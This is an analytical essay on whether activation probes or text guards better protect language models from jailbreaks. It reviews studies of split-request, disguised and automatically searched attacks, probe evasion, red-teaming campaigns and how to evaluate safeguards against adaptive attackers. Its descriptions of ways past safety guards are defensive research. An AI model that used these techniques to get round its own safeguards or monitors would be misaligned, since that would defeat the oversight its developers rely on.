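If an attacker divides a task, the model may not need to process anything harmful. The attacker can ask for several harmless pieces of work in separate conversations and combine the results. The model never receives the whole plan, so its activations can't reveal it. A text guard that checks one conversation at a time has the same problem. This is the best objection to the first premise, and improving the probe wouldn't solve the problem. A developer would have to look for patterns across conversations or accounts.

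If all the parts are in one conversation, the model can connect them, and a probe may detect the result. *NeuroFilter* (2026) tested linear probes that use changes in activations over a conversation. On a collection of harmful requests broken into parts, the probes were more than 80% accurate after three turns for each of six models, and their best accuracies were above 90%. But the paper describes these requests as harder for linear probes, which tend to pick up one concept or a few closely related ones, and suggests training a separate probe for each kind of misuse. Accuracy also doesn't show how many attacks the probes would catch at a low false-positive rate. In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

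An attacker can also split a request into parts and scatter them through a long harmless text in a single prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that such prompts got past the input classifier in Anthropic's earlier system. The harm often became detectable once the model started to answer, because the model put the parts back together. A probe could miss such a request if it reads only the prompt, so reading the answer as well gives it a second chance to detect the harm.

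This is one reason to doubt that harm always affects the activations where a probe reads them. Chua and colleagues found another when they tested jailbreaks that disguised a request as code. The harmfulness signal was weak before the model began its answer and returned only as it wrote. Even if the model has to process the harmful content at some point, the developer still has to read the right layers and tokens.

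### Prompts unlike the training data

Some probes recognise attacks absent from their training data. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), Bailey, Serrano and colleagues trained probes on harmless exchanges and plain harmful ones, then tested them on successful jailbreaks. Logistic probes and small neural networks usually caught at least 90% of the jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, and probes that read the answer did best. The researchers also found that attackers with access to a model's internals could get past such probes.

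For Gemini, the probe Kramár and colleagues selected did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on known jailbreaks, but it missed 42% of reworded attacks, while Flash missed 21%.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, August 2026) found a much worse failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately and together, including a linear probe on a middle layer of Vicuna 7B (an open model from 2023) and a text guard with 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and set the probe's threshold to flag about 1% of a separate set of general instructions.

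Each safeguard was tested against two kinds of attack, and in both the attacker knew which safeguard was in place. One was an automated search that tried a median of 720 fluent prompts per request. The other used a language model to rewrite the request and tried a median of 24. Each attack ran three times, giving 300 attempts against each safeguard.

| Result | No guard | Probe | Text guard |
|---|---|---|---|
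| Plain harmful prompts blocked | – | 89% | 98% |
| Prompts from the automated search blocked | – | 0% | 96% |
| Automated search got harmful help | 74% | 73% | 3% |
| Rewriting got harmful help | 22% | 21% | 19% |
| Similar harmless prompts left unanswered | 8% | 26% | 26% |

The probe blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful prompts and none of the 300 prompts from the search. The highest score among those 300 was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2. Both guards left 26% of the matched harmless prompts unanswered, so the text guard didn't do better on the search simply by being stricter.

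However, the attacker could check every prompt against the probe during the search, but could check prompts against the text guard only in rounds because it took too much compute to run each time. This gave the attacker more feedback about the probe and may have made the text guard look stronger. Rewriting still succeeded in 19% of attempts against the text guard, almost as often as with no guard. An evaluation with only the automated search would have made the text guard look far safer than it was.

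The probe's main weakness was probably that it didn't recognise harm in this style of prompt, so the search had little need to learn to hide harm from it. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the probe on 800 final prompts from one run, of which 700 came from searches against other safeguards or no safeguard at all. The probe blocked only 30 of the 800, so it missed at least 670 prompts from attackers who were not trying to fool it.

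On Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, the probe blocked 48 of 100 attacked prompts. The search had found no way past the probe for these 48, but without any guard the attack had succeeded on only one of them. The blocks are therefore little evidence of how much protection the probe added.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that probes in general recognise harm in unfamiliar prompts, but weaker evidence about the best probes. The study used one simple probe design on small, old models, and the probe was already unreliable on harmless prompts. Production probes are trained on more varied data, and they often read many layers or read the model's answer as well as the prompt.

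### Whether hiding the harm spoils the help

Disguising a request can make the model worse at the task. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues studied two attacks that had got past text guards by splitting up requests and disguising the answers. When they applied the same disguises to GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other.

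The test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Measured from that level, the model kept only

$$\frac{32.3-25}{74.2-25} \approx 15\%$$

of its advantage with the first disguise and about 49% with the second. An attacker who needs correct instructions for a difficult task might get little from the first. But the large difference between the two suggests that attackers may find disguises that cost less, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn.

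These losses don't by themselves favour probes, because the disguises were designed to fool text guards. The argument for probes holds only if hiding from activations is harder than hiding from text. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, evading the probe added almost no difficulty. The automated search got harmful help in 73% of attempts with the probe in place and 74% without it.

The best evidence that probes can be made harder to fool comes from a detector that Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built after breaking an earlier one. The earlier detector, JBShield (2025), calculates one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both are high, so an attacker has to lower only one. In the original tests on Llama 3 8B, one type of attack never succeeded. When Derya and Sunar adapted that attack to JBShield, it succeeded up to 53% of the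 time.

The new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for prompts whose activations resemble neither ordinary harmless prompts nor plain harmful ones. At three layers, it compares the activations of the last five tokens with a refusal direction:

$$F_{\ell,p}(x) = \cos\big(r_\ell, h_{\ell,p}(x)\big).$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the direction at layer $\ell$, and $h_{\ell,p}(x)$ is the activation vector at token $p$. This gives 3 × 5 = 15 numbers for each prompt, which together form a vector $f$. RTV then measures how far $f$ is from the average $\mu$ of each ordinary group, allowing for the group's usual variation $\Sigma$:

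$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

If each prompt were represented by only one number, this would be its distance from the average in standard deviations. For example, if harmless prompts averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a prompt at 0.16 would be three standard deviations away. RTV calculates a prompt's distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group, and flags the prompt if both distances are above a threshold. A plain harmful prompt usually passes, because RTV leaves it to the model's refusal training.

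The attack on JBShield moved activations to an unusual middle position at layer 18, but by layer 32 they had moved back towards the harmful group. This pattern across layers fitted neither group, and RTV caught all 164 prompts from that attack. Derya and Sunar then gave an attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its calibration data and threshold. The better of two new attacks succeeded on 7% of requests and took an average of 515 steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

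According to Derya and Sunar, jailbreaking a model conflicts with evading detection, because it requires suppressing refusal, which disturbs the pattern that a harmless prompt would produce. The new attacks made the model comply about 95% of the time, but they rarely escaped detection as well. The attacks that did both usually succeeded early, which suggests that a few requests were easy to hide and that more computation would not have helped much with the rest.

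This supports the claim that hiding can be difficult, but the paper's measurements at layer 18 count against the explanation. Harmless prompts have positive similarity to the refusal direction, harmful prompts have negative similarity, and attacked prompts are near zero. Suppressing refusal therefore seems to move a prompt towards the harmless group at that layer, which should make hiding easier. The difficulty may instead come from having to match all 15 numbers at once.

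The formula printed for the new attacks also appears to reward distance from the harmless group, although the text describes the opposite aim. This may be only an error in the paper. If the experiments used the formula as printed, it partly undermined the attacks, and a correct version could succeed more than 7% of the time.

RTV would also need a stricter threshold in practice, because the one used in the tests flags about 5% of ordinary prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of prompts RTV caught from the attack on JBShield fell from 100% to 81%. Even at the 5% threshold, RTV caught only 29 of 50 fluent jailbreaks written by a language model that wasn't trying to fool RTV. So 7% is the success rate of one type of attack on one model, and an attacker could choose another type.

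### What attackers can see of each guard

Attackers who know a guard's exact score can tell whether a small change to a prompt helped. If they see only whether the guard blocked the prompt, they learn less from each attempt. How much they can see depends mainly on who runs the guard and whether its weights are public.

| Attacker's access | Text guard | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| A company's online service | Refusals and interrupted answers, but usually no scores | The same |
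| Public weights of the protected model | No direct access to a private guard | Activations, which allow the attacker to train a similar probe |
| Public weights of the guard as well | Exact scores | Exact scores |

An attacker can practise on a copy of a public text guard such as Llama Guard, but not on a copy of a probe on a private model. This advantage comes from secrecy, though, and a company can keep a text guard private too, even if the model it protects is public.

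Hiding the score doesn't stop every attack, since the attacker in Alotaibi and Ahmed's search learned only whether the probe would block a prompt. But the search also used the protected model's output probabilities, which many online services don't provide in full, and the attacker could test hundreds of prompts privately. On a company's service, the company could record each test and close the account after repeated suspicious requests. Probes take little compute to run, which helps the developer in both situations but also lets an attacker with a private copy test many more prompts.

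Anthropic had people attack its final system through an online service. An attacker who fools the probe in this system also avoids the text guard. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that testers found one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. It took 30 hours to find. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

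The earlier cascade of two text guards had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would expect about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none nearly half the time by chance, so the result doesn't show that adding the probe made the system harder to fool. It does show that a probe can replace a text guard as the first stage without an obvious loss of protection, at least against people who can't measure the model's activations.

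Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect cyberattack requests, concluded that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt. This may be partly because harmful and legitimate security questions are similar.

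## Testing a guard against attackers who adapt

An automated search got all of its prompts past Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe, while people attacking Anthropic's final system found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. These results don't show which guard is better, because the attackers had different information, budgets and targets. To compare guards, a developer has to test each one under the same conditions and let attackers adapt their attacks to what they learn.

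### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses attacks collected before the guard existed or without regard to it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the guard and changes the attack in response. Much of the thinking about adaptive tests comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err, such as a slightly altered photo that an image classifier mislabels. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expect researchers to ask which attack could defeat their particular defence and then try it. They call tests against attackers who don't adapt "of very limited utility".

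An old attack can fail against a new defence because researchers tuned it to older defences and it depends on some detail that the new one happens to change. For example, some defences for image classifiers disrupted the calculation that attacks used to find misclassified images. Those attacks stopped working, but the misclassified images still existed, and attackers who knew of the defence found them in other ways.

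Static tests also measure average performance, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a test on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure. An attacker who searches for failures may find one much sooner.

A defence can fail against adaptive attacks even when its inventors tried to test it against them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences that had been tested this way. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that testers must design adaptive attacks for each defence instead of running a standard program. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that defences for language models also tend to fail once attackers adapt to them.

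Calling a test "adaptive" can be misleading. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call an attack dynamic only if it repeatedly queries the target and uses the outcome to improve. They count an attack as static if a language model rewrites the prompt once without seeing the target's response. By that definition, the "adaptive red teaming" prompts in Kramár and colleagues' Gemini study were static, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request once, with no feedback from the probe.

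The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts although nobody had adjusted them to fool it, so an attacker with feedback could probably fool it more often. Kramár and colleagues had first used a more complicated method that made repeated attempts, with feedback on whether each had succeeded. They dropped it because it was not significantly better than a single rewrite. The method may have been weak, or single rewrites may already have worked so often that there was little to gain.

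### Setting the terms before the attack

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recommends a five-step process for developers. They first state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind, and what they assume about those attackers. They then list the safeguards, collect evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The evidence can include static tests and attacks by people or AI systems. The institute also wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence or to review it.

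An adaptive test belongs in the third step, but it depends on choices made in the first. The table shows, with example numbers, what a developer might decide before comparing a probe with a text guard.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Harms | Eight questions about chemical weapons, with a grading guide for each |
| Harmless traffic | 100,000 ordinary conversations and 2,000 questions from working chemists |
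| Threshold | Each guard flags 0.1% of the ordinary conversations |
| Attacker's knowledge | The type of guard and its policy, but not its weights |
| Attacker's feedback | Answers and refusals, but no scores |
| Attacker's budget | 500 hours and 50,000 attempts against each guard |
| Success | Useful answers to at least six questions, with no flag |

The definition of a successful attack should depend on the harm. Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a chemical or biological weapon, so it tests for universal jailbreaks. It acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough. For other harms, such as a working exploit for a known weakness, an attacker might need only one answer, and a test that counts an attack as successful only after six answers would be too lenient on the guard.

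The harmless traffic should resemble what the guard will handle and include the matched requests that expose a guard's reliance on topic or wording. The sample also has to be large. A guard with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless conversations on average, which is too few to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. In 100,000 conversations it raises about 100, and the estimated rate will usually be within a fifth of the true rate.

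Developers should set the guard's threshold before the attack begins and not change it during the test. If they lower it each time an attack succeeds, the guard can look strong against those attacks, but it will also raise more false alarms than the guard they intended to use.

Researchers agree more on how much an attacker should know than on most other choices. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends assuming that attackers at least know the system's design and training method and can query it. Carlini and colleagues go further and normally assume full knowledge of the defence. This follows a principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it becomes public except a small secret, such as a key.

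A secret that a guard relies on must be easy to replace, and attackers must not be able to learn it by using the system. A probe's weights don't clearly meet either condition. A developer can retrain a probe quickly, but a new probe trained on the same examples may miss the same attacks. Attackers can also learn a little about where the probe's threshold lies from each refusal.

A guard that resists attackers with full knowledge should also resist those with less, but the reverse isn't true. A test that gives attackers full knowledge may still overstate the danger to a company that keeps its model and guard private. It is best to test against both kinds of attacker and report the results separately, so that readers can see how much of the protection depends on secrecy.

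### Counting a successful attack

An attack succeeds only if the guard fails to flag it and the model gives a useful answer. Counting only the prompts a guard flags can overstate its value, because many of them might have failed anyway. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama 2, a probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded. A developer can check for this by sending the same prompts to the model without the guard.

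If a guard interrupts an answer, the developer should grade the text the user has already received. A guard that stops a recipe at the last line has flagged the exchange without preventing much harm.

To judge how useful a jailbroken answer is, Anthropic has language models answer each question without safeguards and makes a rubric of the details that recur in their answers. Other language models then count how many of these details the jailbroken answer contains. In the company's earlier public challenge, answers that passed scored an average of 4.8 points over the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. On one question, they scored higher than the unguarded model.

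The lower average is weak evidence that the jailbreaks made the model less capable. Anthropic notes that testers moved to the next question as soon as they passed, so they had no reason to improve their answers. The testers also got feedback from the grader on how good their answers were, which real attackers don't get. On the sixth question, everyone who passed needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Someone who can't recognise a correct answer would find it harder to know when an attack had worked.

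Automated graders make mistakes that can affect the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, and a second grader found that 167 of these were harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate against most safeguards by 7 to 9 percentage points. When given the same answer twice, the grader changed its verdict 4.7% of the time. A person who checked 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, judged 494 to be successful attacks, while the graders had counted 402. Such errors can reverse the ranking of two similar guards, but they are too small to explain the difference between a guard that stops almost every attack and one that stops almost none.

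### Equal false alarms and equal effort

A fair comparison requires both guards to have the same false-positive rate on the same traffic. If one guard returns only a verdict, as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash did, the developer can measure its false-positive rate and set the other guard's threshold to match.

Equal effort is harder to define, because it can be measured in attempts or in money. Giving attackers the same number of attempts against each guard makes sense for a company's online service, where each attempt costs about the same and risks drawing attention. But an attacker with private copies of the guards pays for computing power, and can make more attempts against a probe than against a text guard for the same money. The two measures could therefore favour different guards.

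Timm and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit FAR.AI, measured effort in money. In July 2026 they tested four leading models, with their safeguards, against the same 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five fields.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
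|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The lower limit for the last two models comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results. The limit is a statistical estimate of what an attacker using the same method would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists.

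Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini. The random attacks still showed where the safeguards were weakest, since the combinations of model and field ranked in nearly the same order under both methods. A low-effort automated test can therefore help a developer decide where to look, even if it greatly underestimates what a skilled attacker would find.

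None of these tests was adaptive, because Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that search against the target. They plan to add them later. The comparison between models is fair because all four faced the same attacks, but the costs don't show how much an attacker who learns from each failure would need to spend.

It is debatable whether a defence is more robust just because it takes more effort to break. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is right when the attacker has a private copy of the system and plenty of computing power. But for a guard on an online service, raising the effort from an hour to several weeks could make many attackers give up, and would give the company more time to notice the rest.

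The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of how to use such measurements in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Testers estimate how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards. The developer enters this estimate into a model of how many people would try, how many would give up, and how much harm the rest could do. The result depends on uncertain assumptions, but it helps the developer decide whether 30 hours of work per jailbreak is enough protection.

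### Testing again after a fix

When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can add similar examples to the guard's training data. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system, splitting the prompts into an older half and a newer half. A language model wrote variations on the jailbreaks in the older half, and the company trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two.

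This shows that a guard can learn to recognise later attacks from earlier ones. But the later attackers were not trying to fool the new classifier, so this was a static test of it. Only a new round of attacks could show whether the fix had solved the problem or whether attackers would find other ways past the classifier. The new classifier also flagged 21.5% of one set of harmless advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%, so a developer also has to remeasure false positives.

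A guard needs to be tested again when it protects a new model, even if the guard itself hasn't changed. Davies, whose team has worked with most leading developers on their safeguards, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a model's general ability accounts for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak. Davies also says that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, so last year's result may overstate how well the same guard works today.

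The AI Security Institute recommends a continuous source of evidence, such as a programme that pays people for reporting jailbreaks. The developer can then respond when the estimated risk rises, without waiting for the next planned test.

### The attacks on Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ are among the largest adaptive tests of a system with a probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues gave testers online access to each guarded model and asked them to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The payment rose with the number of questions answered, up to $25,000 or $35,000 depending on the campaign.

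A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got passing answers, with at least half an unguarded model's rubric score, to more than five questions. The researchers tested four systems:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that passed all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text guards for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One text guard for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
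| Cascade of two text guards | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and text guard combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final system's rate is about a quarter of the old system's, which looks like a large improvement. But it rests on a single vulnerability. To see how much could be chance, suppose that both systems were equally easy to break. Testers made 198,000 of the 893,000 attempts on these two systems against the final one, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities had a probability of

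$$q = \frac{198}{893} \approx 0.222$$

of turning up there. The probability that at most one of them did is

$$(1-q)^{14} + 14\,q\,(1-q)^{13} \approx 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149.$$

A split at least this favourable to the final system would therefore arise about 15% of the time even if nothing had improved. If testers had found no vulnerability in the final system, leaving only the old system's 13, the figure would have been about 4%. If they had made 695,000 attempts against it and found vulnerabilities at the same rate, they would have found three or four, and a result like that would arise by chance only 1% to 2.5% of the time. The data are consistent with a real improvement, but testers made too few attempts to establish one.

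Even the 15% is probably too low, because the calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent. One skilled tester may find several related ones, which makes lopsided results more common.

For the last two systems, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum payment and showed testers the old questions with their rubrics. The higher payment and the examples should have helped the testers, which makes the low number of vulnerabilities more impressive. The new questions could have made the task easier or harder. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first campaign to Sonnet 4.5 in the last.

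The number of attempts isn't a perfect measure of effort either. The researchers counted attempts only from testers with more than 5% of their requests refused, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This is sensible, but it makes the count depend partly on how often the guard refuses. A tester who sends thousands of automated variations also adds far more attempts than one who spends a week on a single idea.

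The campaign tested the whole system, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would do without the text guard and the model's refusal training. To measure the probe's contribution, Anthropic would have had to give similar testers the system with and without the probe.

Testers in the paid programme made 569,000 attempts against the cascade of two text guards without finding an attack that passed all eight questions. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The final system withstood about a third as many attempts in the programme, and attackers with more skill or better tools could find universal jailbreaks for it too.

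### When two guards miss the same attack

Developers often use several guards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two guards can each block an exchange and each misses 10% of attacks, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula, which is equivalent to this:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{m_i(1-m_i)}.$$

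Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two guards' miss rates, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of their misses (counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0), and $\rho$ is the correlation between those misses. When both miss rates are 10%, the formula becomes 1% + 9% × $\rho$.

| Correlation between misses | Attacks that both guards miss |
|---|---|
| −0.11, the lowest possible here | 0% |
| 0, independent errors | 1% |
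| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1, identical errors | 10% |

A second guard helps much less if its misses are even moderately correlated with the first guard's. At a correlation of 0.5, it reduces misses from 10% to 5.5%, which is still useful, but an independent guard would reduce them to 1%.

The formula doesn't apply to an ordinary cascade, where an attack succeeds if either guard misses it. If the first guard misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 10% of those it receives, the cascade misses 2% + 98% × 10% = 11.8% of attacks.

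A finding that two guards make independent errors also applies to a particular collection of attacks, and an attacker can use others. Suppose the errors are independent on a test set, and 1% of the prompts get past both guards. Someone who tries 100 similar prompts, each with an independent 1% chance, has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker with feedback doesn't choose prompts at random and may succeed sooner. Such an attacker ends up using the prompts that both guards miss, however rare they were in the test set.

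For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements, which can give very different results:

- **The same requests:** the attacker attacks each guard separately, and the researchers check whether both fail on the same harmful requests, even if the successful prompts differ.
- **The same prompts:** both guards receive identical prompts, and the researchers count how often they fail together.
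- **The whole system:** the attacker attacks all the guards at once.

An attacker may find one wording of a request that gets past a probe and another that gets past a text guard. Both guards have then failed on the same request, but not on the same prompt if each catches the wording that got past the other. In that case, the whole system fails only if the attacker can find a third wording that gets past both.

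Alotaibi and Ahmed took all three measurements on seven safeguards, including two probes and a text guard. When they attacked the safeguards separately, the correlations between pairs without the text guard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. These differences make any two safeguards appear to fail together, so the experiment couldn't show that any pair shared weaknesses beyond this effect.

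The measurement on identical prompts had a different problem. The correlation between one filter and one of the probes was 1 only because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. Comparing each safeguard with an unguarded model on the same prompts makes this obvious.

The researchers then attacked several combinations of safeguards on Vicuna 7B. The table compares the attacks' success rate with two figures from the tests that attacked each safeguard alone. One of these, the prediction, is the share of requests on which every safeguard in the combination had failed.

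| Combination | Best single safeguard | Prediction | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| A probe and a prompt encouraging refusal | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Six safeguards, without the text guard | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

Adding a second probe gave no measurable extra protection. Six safeguards together did better than the best of them alone, but worse than predicted. They also did much worse than they would have if they failed independently. In that case, multiplying the attacks' success rates against each safeguard gives a combined success rate of only 14%.

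Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards. For the pairs, though, most of it could come from randomness in the attack. Without any safeguards, the attack succeeded about 74% of the time, and two runs had a correlation of 0.62. The formula then gives

$$0.74^2 + 0.62 \times 0.74 \times 0.26 \approx 0.67,$$

so two runs against no safeguards at all would both succeed on about 67% of requests. That is the same as the prediction for the two probes. Each search misses some requests by bad luck, and requiring several separate searches to succeed makes a combination look safer than it is.

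A developer shouldn't calculate a system's strength from separate tests of its parts. The AI Security Institute's example safety case does suggest testing components separately and combining the results, because testing everything at once is often impractical. A developer who does this should at least check the combined estimate by attacking the complete system on a smaller scale.

Combined safeguards also need to be tested on harmless requests. When seven safeguards were tested one at a time on 100 harmless prompts that resembled the attacks, 60 prompts were refused under at least one of them. When all seven were used together, 83 prompts went unanswered, including 23 that the model had answered with each safeguard on its own.

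### What zero results in 300 attempts can establish

Alotaibi and Ahmed report two striking zeros. On Vicuna, a probe detected none of 300 attack prompts. On Llama 2, all seven safeguards together let through none of 300 attacks. Neither result proves that the true rate is zero. If an event has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

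$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

So if the trials were independent, the probe could be detecting up to about 1% of such prompts, and the seven safeguards could be letting through up to about 1% of such attacks. A probe that catches 1% of attacks is almost as useless as one that catches none. But if the safeguards let through 1% of attacks, someone who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

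Each set of 300 trials came from three runs on the same 100 harmful requests, so the trials were not fully independent. If the repeated runs added no information, there would effectively be only 100 trials, and the limit would rise to about 3%.

The absence of successful attacks against the seven safeguards is also less impressive than it looks, because Llama 2 is hard to jailbreak even without them. The same kind of attack succeeded in only 44 of 300 attempts with no safeguards. If only about 44 of the attacks posed a real challenge, the safeguards could be missing up to 7% of those. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore report that they found no successful attack within their budget, and do not claim a success rate of zero. The 7% limit also applies only to this type of attack, and a different one might succeed more often.

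With all seven safeguards in place, Llama 2 answered none of the 500 harmless prompts in the test. This makes the finding of zero successful attacks even less useful, because a system that refuses everything will pass any test that counts only successful attacks.
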